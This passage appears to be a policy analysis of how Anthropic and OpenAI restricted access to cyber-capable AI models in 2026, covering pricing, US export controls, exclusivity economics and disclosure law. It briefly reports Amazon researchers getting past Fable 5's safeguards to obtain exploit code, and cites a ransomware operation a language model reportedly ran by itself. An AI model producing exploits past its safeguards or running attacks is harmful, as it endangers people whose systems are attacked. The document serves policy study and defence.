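| Red Team Access | Organisations | Exploit development and authorised test attacks | 75 |
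| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and can expect a decision in about two days. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic moved the existing Glasswing members to that level. Members may use the models on their own systems, but need separate approval for each security service they sell to others.

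### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI planned for many more users from the start. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber and said it would expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, provided they passed identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

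The next release, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went to a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse fewer security requests and did not expect it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5, according to the company's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

In August OpenAI divided access into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and added GPT-5.6-Cyber to Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that OpenAI had delayed another model, Astra, days earlier because Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

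OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows what the restricted model adds by reporting how often OpenAI's models carried out advanced requests in tests, such as building an exploit chain or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them and GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%, or 2% with Daybreak Blue access.

The difference in skill was much less clear. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, which tests turning known flaws into exploits, but Sol did better on the standard setting of ExploitBench, a harder test that leaves more of the target's defences switched on. The general model already had many of the same skills, so OpenAI was mostly restricting access to a model that refuses less.

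GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, seems to be a larger step. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and OpenAI raised its rating of the model's cyber capability from High to Critical, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*. OpenAI first limited it to a few approved customers because it could strengthen cyberattacks, as Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

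Individuals can now apply only for Daybreak Blue. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, according to OpenAI. Daybreak Red is for organisations, and those that want GPT-6 Cyber need further approval. Customers may not resell access or build it into products for others. OpenAI says that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access.

### Was any of this an exclusive sale?

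Neither company appears to have promised a customer that it would refuse others. The first Glasswing group included direct competitors, among them three large cloud providers and two security firms. Cisco took part in both companies' programmes. The contracts aren't public, but Anthropic would have broken any general promise of exclusivity when it added 150 organisations, and again when it opened applications.

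Prices also give little sign that customers paid for scarcity.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Who can use it | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Glasswing participants | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Anyone | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Glasswing participants | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Vetted users | $8 | $40 |
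| GPT-6 Cyber | November | Separately approved organisations | $20 | $100 |

The clearest comparison is between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because they are the same model, but Mythos 5 has no safeguards on hacking. Glasswing participants paid nothing extra for Mythos 5. Both versions cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, so public customers paid the higher price too. The price of a restricted Mythos model fell by 68% between April and November, while the models improved.

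GPT-6 Cyber may be an exception. According to TrustList, its price is well above those of OpenAI's general GPT-6 models. OpenAI may be charging for scarcity, but the model may also cost more to run, and checking a small number of customers is expensive. OpenAI offers no public version of the same model whose price could be compared.

The restriction has lasted longer for some parts of the capability than for others. The public got a Mythos-class model after nine weeks. After six months, independent researchers could apply to use a newer one with looser safeguards. Exploit development is still limited to approved organisations. OpenAI's specialised models may never reach the public. OpenAI has closed GPT-5.5-Cyber to new customers and will remove it from its developer service in February 2027.

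Most customers wanted to fix security flaws. Both companies' higher access levels allow exploit development, but only for tests that the system's owner has authorised. The known exception is the US National Security Agency. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a Financial Times report that the agency uses Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers work there to adapt it. It is unclear whether the agency has used Mythos in live operations, as Curry (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*.

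If the report is right, Anthropic supplies attackers and defenders at the same time. An attacker that had bought exclusive use would be unlikely to have accepted this, since the defenders' patches fix flaws it could have exploited.

### How big the jump was

Several outside testers found Mythos Preview was a clear advance. The AI Security Institute runs two simulations of long, multistep cyberattacks, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. XBOW, a security testing company, called it a "significant step up over all existing models" on its test of web exploits. Both results appear in Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), so Anthropic chose which assessments to quote.

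Speed may be part of the advance. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The flaw was already public, so the result mostly shows how little time users may have to install a patch.

Mozilla's experience suggests that Mythos Preview also helped find flaws. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Some of the increase could have come from a longer or better organised search. A fair test would give both models the same code, budget and staff.

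### What the participants fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Anthropic gave no total for how many flaws its partners had fixed.

Anthropic published more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. These are the figures for severe flaws.

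| Stage, as of 22 May | Severe flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, of those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the severe flaws that Anthropic reported. Across all severity levels, they had patched only 6% (97 of 1,596), according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Many of the reports were recent, and some patches go unannounced, so both shares probably understate what maintainers would eventually fix. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

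Companies working on their own code moved faster. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that used the public Opus 4.7 model, helped its customers patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These may have been easier or less serious flaws, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better. But it suggests that having staff who can change the code matters at least as much as having the strongest model.

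This supports an argument for wider access. A patch to Linux protects everyone who installs it, but nobody at Microsoft or Google will fix software a hospital wrote for itself. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, and the 200 or so in Glasswing by June were at most about 0.1% of that number. But giving more people the means to find flaws in open-source software would have sent more reports to maintainers who were already overloaded.

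OpenAI has published examples of flaws found with its model, but less about how many flaws its customers fixed. Its staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine to escape one of the engine's protective barriers. They reported both to Google, which issued a fix. They also found three critical flaws in a popular database, and more than 400 flaws in an operating system kernel that could give an attacker greater control of a machine. In August, OpenAI was still working with the maintainers to repair the database and kernel.

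### Why the companies restricted access

Restricting a new model's release gives defenders time to prepare. An attacker can use a model on the day it comes out, while a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it, so releasing the model to everyone at once gives attackers an early advantage. A joint report by three security groups warned that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders had limited time. A few dozen well-chosen organisations can protect many people in that time because they maintain software that billions use.

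The main problem with this explanation is that the head start was short. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after Glasswing began, less than the 90 days that software makers usually get to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. In late May, most of the severe open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched. Anthropic answers that Fable 5's classifiers keep the public from using its hacking skills, so defenders keep their head start as long as the classifiers work.

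**Market power.** Restricted access can be worth a lot to a developer even if the developer never promises exclusivity. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and argues that selective access lets both companies earn money from their models while keeping the models from attackers. In the illustration, two hundred approved customers spending $500,000 each would pay $100 million in total, as much as the sole buyer, and the developer could add more customers.

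The developers also compete with some of the companies they approve. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* reports that Claude Security later ran on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's enterprise customers. Anthropic doesn't accept applications for products that let a security firm's customers send requests directly to a Mythos model with looser cyber safeguards, so rival firms can't yet offer them. That rule makes misuse easier to control, but it also gives Anthropic an advantage in selling security tools. This is close to the case in Katz and Shapiro's work on licensing where an inventor keeps a major innovation from its competitors.

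Falling prices, wider access, and competition between the two developers count against this explanation. A firm that Anthropic turned away in May could apply to OpenAI, although OpenAI's model might not have been as good.

Anthropic may have restricted Mythos Preview for publicity, or because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted it. The model's price was two and a half times that of its successor, which suggests that it was expensive to run. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic included it in subscriptions for only two weeks and said it would do so again when it had enough capacity. A shortage would also make withholding the model cheap. In the illustration, a new model adds $5 billion a year to the revenue of a developer earning $50 billion, so holding it back for nine weeks costs about $860 million, but it costs almost nothing if the developer couldn't have served the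 extra customers anyway.

Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising, particularly for a company that hopes to sell shares. Customers hear that the model is exceptionally powerful, and most of them can't test it. But publicity alone can't easily explain the AI Security Institute's and Mozilla's results.

### What would tell these explanations apart

The three explanations predict different things about who gets access, when access widens and what it costs.

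| Evidence | Time for defenders | Market power | Limited computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First customers | Those whose software protects the most people | Those who spend most or help the developer compete | Those who will pay most for scarce capacity |
| Access widens when | Patches are out or safeguards work | A rival offers something similar | New computing power becomes available |
| Price of restricted access | Close to cost, or subsidised | Higher than for a public version of the same model | High for every user, then falling |

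The choice of first customers fits either explanation, because companies such as Microsoft and Google maintain critical software and also spend heavily on AI. The donations and credits for open-source maintainers fit the first explanation better, since volunteers are unlikely to spend much. But free credits can also get large companies used to a product before they have to pay for it.

The June release is more informative because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price. A shortage of computing power therefore can't explain why Anthropic sold one to everyone and the other only to approved users. Anthropic limited subscription use to manage the shortage, and it checked who the users were to address the danger. The shortage could still explain much of the restriction between April and June, when the public had no version.

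The equal price is also evidence against a simple form of market power, in which approved customers pay extra. Anthropic could still benefit less directly, such as through an advantage for its own security products or a larger share of customers' other work. To test for that, an analyst would need records of who applied, who was refused and why. The commercial explanation would become much stronger if security firms that compete with Claude Security waited longer than equally careful firms that don't.

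Internal documents from before April would help most. They could show whether Anthropic based the public release date on progress on safeguards, the arrival of new computing capacity or what it expected OpenAI to release.

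## Assessing a government as the only buyer

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly chose the customers for their restricted models, but in June 2026 the US government overrode Anthropic's choice. A foreign agency that wants sole use of an offensive capability can do little except offer money, while the developer's home government can also forbid sales to anyone else, demand access, and punish the developer for refusing. An analyst who treats the home government as an ordinary bidder will probably overestimate the price it would pay.

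### How a sole lawful buyer lowers the price

Exclusivity is normally expensive because the seller gives up other sales. If the law already forbids those sales, the seller gives up nothing by promising not to make them. The ban also eases the commitment problem, because the government can prosecute a developer that secretly sells to someone else, although it must first detect the sale.

Suppose the government and the developer split the gain from a deal equally. The price is then

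price = (V + A − G) / 2

where V is what sole use is worth to the government, A is what the developer would earn if the talks failed, and G is what the government would gain if they failed. A and G are negative if failure would cause a loss. In the illustration with invented numbers, V is $100 million a year. The table leaves out the cost of serving the customer.

| What happens if the talks fail | A | G | Price for a year |
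|---|---|---|---|
| Another buyer pays $100m for sole use | $100m | 0 | $100m |
| Another buyer does so and harms the government | $100m | −$80m | $140m |
| The law forbids every other sale | 0 | 0 | $50m |
| The law forbids other sales and the government punishes the developer | −$50m | 0 | $25m |
| The same, but the punishment also hurts the government | −$50m | −$30m | $40m |

Without a ban, the developer could sell to two buyers for $40 million each. With a ban, the capability is worth $100 million to the government instead of $40 million, but the developer's revenue falls from $80 million to $50 million. A ban is also much cheaper for the government than outbidding a rival it fears, which would cost $140 million in this example.

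The equal split is only an assumption. A government that could make one final offer might push the price close to zero, while a developer with the only suitable model could hold out for a higher price.

Punishment can cost a large developer far more than the sale is worth. In the illustration, a new model adds $5 billion a year to the revenue of a developer earning $50 billion, so suspending the model for 19 days costs the developer about $260 million. With that loss, the formula gives a price of −$80 million, meaning the developer would hand over the capability for nothing and accept other burdens worth $80 million to avoid the suspension. But the threat works only if the developer believes it, and a government that needs the model may hesitate to carry it out.

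Low prices can reduce future supply. A company that trains a general model for ordinary customers will build it whatever the government pays, but a specialist exploit firm with one poorly paying customer may close, move abroad or sell in secret. A government that relies on such firms has a reason to pay more than the lowest price they would accept.

### The June 2026 export order

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter's main requirement, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

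US export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 barred access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the restrictions as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

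The government never fully explained its reasons in public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

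The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration held that Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic answered that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

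If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order kept very little from foreign attackers. The government hasn't published an assessment that would confirm or refute this. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, told Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

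In a second letter on 26 June, the department allowed a list of approved organisations to give their staff, including foreign employees, access to Mythos 5, and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it too. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. It also agreed to find and fix security problems on its own initiative, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments also includes earlier government access to important new models, staff to work alongside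 government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government research.

These commitments resemble the negative price in the formula, because the developer gave the government something valuable and received permission to keep trading. The comparison is loose, since some of the commitments continued earlier cooperation and Anthropic may have wanted to make others anyway. No public evidence suggests the government sought exclusive use.

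The order's legal basis was weak in places. According to Mayer Brown, the department had long advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if the foreigners never received the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that access is hard to call a release of technology, because users see the model's answers but never its weights. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, however, judged the legal authority plausible (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

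A customer of Anthropic sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. A developer with a lead of a few months can't wait for a court to decide whether an order is lawful, so even an order that may be unlawful gives the government bargaining power.

### Whether the order gave anyone exclusivity

Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that even some analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, lost access to the model. They may still have been able to use earlier versions.

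Some of the roughly 200 organisations with access to the older Mythos Preview kept it throughout the first part of the shutdown. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* names Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos among them. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been about to join but lost its place.

From 26 to 30 June, Mythos 5 was available only to organisations on the government's list. There were more than 100 of them, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026), so this was restricted access, with the government choosing the customers. Nobody paid to have others excluded or was promised that the exclusion would last, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

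An export control is also a poor way to make a government the sole user. It can stop foreign customers, but an American company whose staff are all citizens or permanent residents needs no licence. The June order affected all users only because Anthropic couldn't tell which ones were foreign. To keep a capability for itself, the government would need a contract or a different law.

Other developers also felt pressure. On 26 June, according to Mayer Brown, another company said it was limiting a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. A presidential order of 2 June had described such cooperation as voluntary. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for safety testing but objected to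 "the government picking the customers".

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

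Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government which didn't trust the company could simply stop buying from it. The government's lawyer answered that the department had to act quickly because of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If a buyer only stops buying, A (the seller's payoff without a deal) is zero, but if it also damages the seller's other business, A becomes negative and the buyer can get a lower price or better terms.

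Courts have split on whether the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the label was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate label under a different law, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That ruling left the company shut out of military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

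Meanwhile the department found other suppliers. By 1 May it had announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The department wanted to "prevent AI vendor lock", according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

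A government with several suppliers loses little by rejecting any one company's terms, which raises G and lowers what each company can charge. But the department hasn't disclosed what it pays, so we can't tell from the deals how far prices fell. The deals also have little to do with exclusivity, since most of these companies sell AI to the public.

The government's power had limits too. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, so the department accepted a written limit on surveillance from a supplier it wanted. Mills reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos while the department was trying to exclude its maker, Anthropic. A punishment is harder to sustain when part of the government wants the product. Anthropic's total revenue also kept growing quickly, which suggests that losing military contracts hurt it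 much less financially than a long shutdown would have.

### Has any government bought exclusive use?

No confirmed contract that gives a government exclusive use of an offensive AI capability appears to be public. The NSA's reported use of Mythos is the closest case involving a leading model, but companies also had access to it, and Mills notes that British intelligence did too, through the UK's AI Security Institute.

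The specialist firm Trenchant sold its exploits only to the United States and close allies. Although several governments shared access, and the known tools were exploits rather than AI models, the case suggests that a government may want to exclude its rivals but not its allies. Two allies that coordinate their attacks would expose fewer flaws than two governments that do not coordinate, so the value of d is probably higher between allies.

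An exclusive contract would very likely be classified, and a specialist firm has fewer customers and investors who might notice one. The lack of a public example is therefore weak evidence that no such contracts exist.

### Whether to report a flaw or keep it

A government that buys an exploit has to decide whether to use the flaw or tell the software's maker. In the United States, agencies make this decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose public charter dates from 2017. An agency with a newly discovered flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies. A board of officials from intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments weighs how useful the flaw is for spying against how many people use the software and how likely somebody else is to find it. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the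 maker within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

Software flaws that the US government buys can escape the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, its review of whether to disclose flaws it knows about. A seller can forbid an agency to share the details of a flaw, and the process's charter recognises that such agreements may restrict disclosure. A seller can also withhold the details from the agency. The FBI paid Azimuth Security to unlock an iPhone in 2016, then said it hadn't bought the technical information needed for a review. A hacking service built on an AI model would create the same problem, because the agency would receive stolen data and might never learn which flaw the model had used.

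An exclusive buyer can more easily disclose a flaw, because the seller has no other customers whose exploits would stop working and so has less reason to forbid disclosure. But exclusivity also makes the flaw more valuable to keep secret.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sole use of a flaw is worth $10 million a year to a spy agency, and that criminals who found it would do $500 million of damage at home. Keeping the flaw secret is worthwhile for the country only if the chance of criminals finding it is below 2% a year. If a rival agency already had the flaw and this reduced its value to 40% (d = 0.4), it would be worth only $4 million a year, and the threshold would fall to 0.8%. The sole holder therefore has a reason to accept a larger risk to its own citizens' computers.

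An agency may accept more risk than the country should. If it worries about only a fifth of the damage, perhaps because hospitals and businesses bear the rest, it will keep the flaw secret until the yearly chance of rediscovery reaches 10%. A board with civilian members can correct some of this bias, but only if it learns about the flaw. As AI makes rediscovery more likely, an agency that relies on old estimates will also keep flaws secret for too long.

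The best-known failure involved EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for years. The agency warned Microsoft after losing control of the exploit, and Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread through computers that still lacked the patch, including many in British hospitals.

Exclusive use of a model could leave far more systems exposed than one hidden exploit would. If a spy agency had been the only customer for Mythos Preview, the defenders who found thousands of severe flaws with it would have had to find them some other way. A board that considers flaws one at a time would struggle with thousands of them, and users would remain exposed during each delay.

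Defenders made a related complaint about the June order. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes critics who wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Defenders lost only the newest models, and for less than three weeks, but an exclusive contract could last for years.

### The case for and against state exclusivity

Selling a dangerous capability to only one government leaves fewer places from which it can leak, although each one becomes a more attractive target. Supporters of state exclusivity can argue that this arrangement makes the capability easier to contain, because there are fewer accounts to watch and the government can screen users and prosecute anyone who leaks. But the theft at Trenchant happened at a firm that supplied only friendly governments, and EternalBlue escaped from a government agency.

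Accountability is a better argument for making a government the only buyer, because without government control a company decides who gets the capability. The Next Web points out that during the June shutdown Anthropic was apparently deciding case by case which organisations could keep Mythos Preview. Voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and legislators and judges can question what the government does.

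The events of 2026 partly support this argument. Congress questioned Kessler, a customer challenged the June order in court, and one judge ruled against the Pentagon. But this all happened because the government acted against an unwilling company that could publicise the dispute. Under a secret exclusive contract, the seller would be willing, no excluded customer would have clear grounds to sue, and perhaps only a few legislators would know.

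Controls on the government were weak even when it acted in public. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. An opinion article in Transformer, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, called export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had.

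A government with sole use of a powerful hacking model could also turn it on journalists, political opponents or the legislators meant to supervise it. Those targets would have no comparable tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Contract terms such as Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance offer some protection, but the Pentagon dispute shows that a government may punish a company for insisting on them. A rule allowing "all lawful purposes" protects people only as well as the law does, and secrecy makes it harder to discover that an agency has broken the law.

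Excluded states are likely to respond, because a state that expects to lose access has a reason to fund another developer, buy elsewhere or steal the model. After the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited it as a warning about depending on American technology, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. These were political statements and don't show that any country retaliated with restrictions of its own.

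That response would reduce the value of exclusivity. In the illustration, a two-year exclusive right is worth $200 million if no rival catches up and $140 million if one does after 12 months. A government that provokes its rivals into building an equal model a year sooner therefore loses $60 million and faces better-armed opponents afterwards. Sharing with allies would give fewer states a reason to respond this way, but the capability could then leak from more places.

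The arguments about control support giving a government the power to block dangerous sales more than they support making it the only user. During the last days of the June order, the government decided who could have Mythos 5, and more than 100 organisations could still use it to repair their systems. That arrangement gave officials broad discretion but didn't require them to keep the flaws secret.

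## Choosing measures that weaken the incentive

An exclusive sale isn't always harmful. If a browser maker bought sole use of a model for a month and fixed every browser flaw the model found, its users would be safer. A policy should discourage supplying attackers and leaving flaws unrepaired. The number of buyers matters mainly because it affects both.

### Which sales do the most damage

A rough estimate of the damage from a sale is

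damage = number of attackers supplied × damage each could do × share of flaws left unrepaired

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hostile state could do $500 million of damage with a capability and each of 40 criminal groups could do $50 million. An open sale would give the capability to all 41 attackers. A sale only to defenders would give it to none of them directly, but it might leak to the hostile state, with a 5% chance if one defender has it and a 10% chance if several do.

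| Who gets the capability | Attackers supplied | Flaws repaired | Expected damage | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile state | 1 | None | $500m | The buyer, over everyone it can attack |
| One defender | None, unless it leaks | 10% | $23m | The defender, over competitors whose flaws it finds |
| A few approved defenders | None, unless it leaks | 50% | $25m | The developer, which chooses them |
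| Anyone who pays | 41 | 60% | $1,000m | No single holder |

With these numbers, an open sale does less damage than a sale to the hostile state only if defenders repair more than 80% of the flaws. By late May 2026, open-source maintainers had patched only 14% of the severe flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. According to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished, a Microsoft manager told colleagues in May that Mythos Preview was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them. In April alone, it had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software.

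An open sale also reaches attackers who could not have used older tools. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue that AI agents have sharply lowered the skill an attacker needs. They cite a ransomware operation in July 2026 that a language model carried out entirely by itself. They expect attackers to gain more in the short term, although wide access may help defenders in the long run.

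Supplying one defender looks about as safe as supplying a small group until the hostile state gets an equal model elsewhere. The state could then do $450 million of damage if the sole defender had repaired 10% of the flaws, but $250 million if a group had repaired half. Supplying several defenders is therefore better when the developer's lead is short.

The formula leaves out the power that restricted sale gives the developer, which is the main reason to favour open sale. A private company that sells only to approved users decides which hospitals and banks can check their own systems with the best tools. The company can reduce this problem later by approving more defenders, but it can't take a capability back from 40 criminal groups that got it through open sale.

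### Why banning exclusivity could spread misuse

In the running illustration, a sole buyer would pay $100 million a year and two buyers would pay $40 million each. If a law only bans exclusive contracts, the developer can sell to two attackers and still earn $80 million a year. The ban would then cut the developer's revenue by a fifth and double the number of attackers.

Suppose the developer also expects legal risk and lost customers to cost it the same amount whether it sells to one buyer or two. The ban prevents the sale only if that amount is between $80 million and $100 million. If it is lower, the developer sells to both buyers. If it is higher, the developer wouldn't have made the exclusive sale anyway.

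A careless ban could also make software flaws harder to fix. Researchers who find a flaw often tell only the software's maker until a patch is ready, and the ban could make this temporary exclusivity illegal.

Contract terms that stop a developer from reporting flaws or supplying defenders are a better target. Suppose a sole buyer would pay $50 million, while two buyers would pay $20 million each. If a law made these terms unenforceable and defenders then fixed half of the flaws a buyer would have used, the exclusive sale would bring in $25 million and the sale to two buyers $20 million in total. The developer would still earn more from one buyer, so the law would give it no new reason to add a second attacker. But a developer could still keep an unwritten promise not to report anything, so the law would work better with a duty to report serious flaws.

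### The law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

None of the laws below bans the exclusive sale of an offensive capability as such. The table gives the main rules as of December 2026.

| Measure | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties | Justice Department policy is not to charge good-faith researchers under the main hacking law | Since September 2026, makers must report flaws that attackers are using | Makers of consumer smart devices must publish a way to report flaws |
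| Differential access | Mostly voluntary; California requires large developers to publish a safety framework | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks | Mostly voluntary, with testing by the AI Security Institute |
| Export licences | Cover tools for intrusion software, with exceptions for much security work | Cover similar tools, and some unlisted surveillance products | Cover similar tools under national rules |
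| Sanctions on brokers | Treasury and State Department powers, used in February 2026 | Separate cyber sanctions since 2019 | Separate cyber sanctions since 2020 |
| Liability | Mostly state negligence and product law | Strict liability for defective software sold from 9 December 2026 | A 1987 product law with uncertain reach over software |
| Competition law | Courts weigh each exclusive deal's effects | Most deals are exempt if neither side has over 30% of its market | A similar 30% threshold |
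| Disclosure | Public companies disclose material contracts, but not classified details | Regulators can demand documents about powerful models | Public bodies publish contracts, with security exemptions |
| Whistleblowing | Protection for reports of securities fraud, and for some AI safety staff in California | Protection for reports of many breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Protection for public-interest reports, but not if the report is itself a crime |

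Much of this law leaves gaps around national security. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's product liability rules compensate people rather than companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most risk management by AI developers remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legally required.

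### Bug bounties and software makers' bids

A bounty raises what a seller can earn by getting a flaw fixed, which makes selling the flaw to an attacker less attractive. The largest bounties have grown, but brokers still advertise higher payouts.

| Target | Software maker's top bounty | Crowdfense's advertised offer |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by the user | $2m, or over $5m with bonuses | $5–7m |
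| Android phone, with no action by the user | $1.5m | $5m |
| Chrome browser on a desktop computer | $250,000, plus bonuses | $1.5m |

Apple doubled its top award to $2 million in November 2025. It also pays bonuses for attacks that defeat Lockdown Mode, the iPhone's strictest security setting, and for flaws in test versions of its software. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* reports that Google's top reward of $1.5 million requires the attacker to defeat the security chip in its Pixel phones and keep access afterwards. Without lasting access, the reward is $750,000. The two companies' targets don't match exactly, and all these figures are maximums. Apple has paid about 800 researchers since 2020, an average of roughly $44,000 each.

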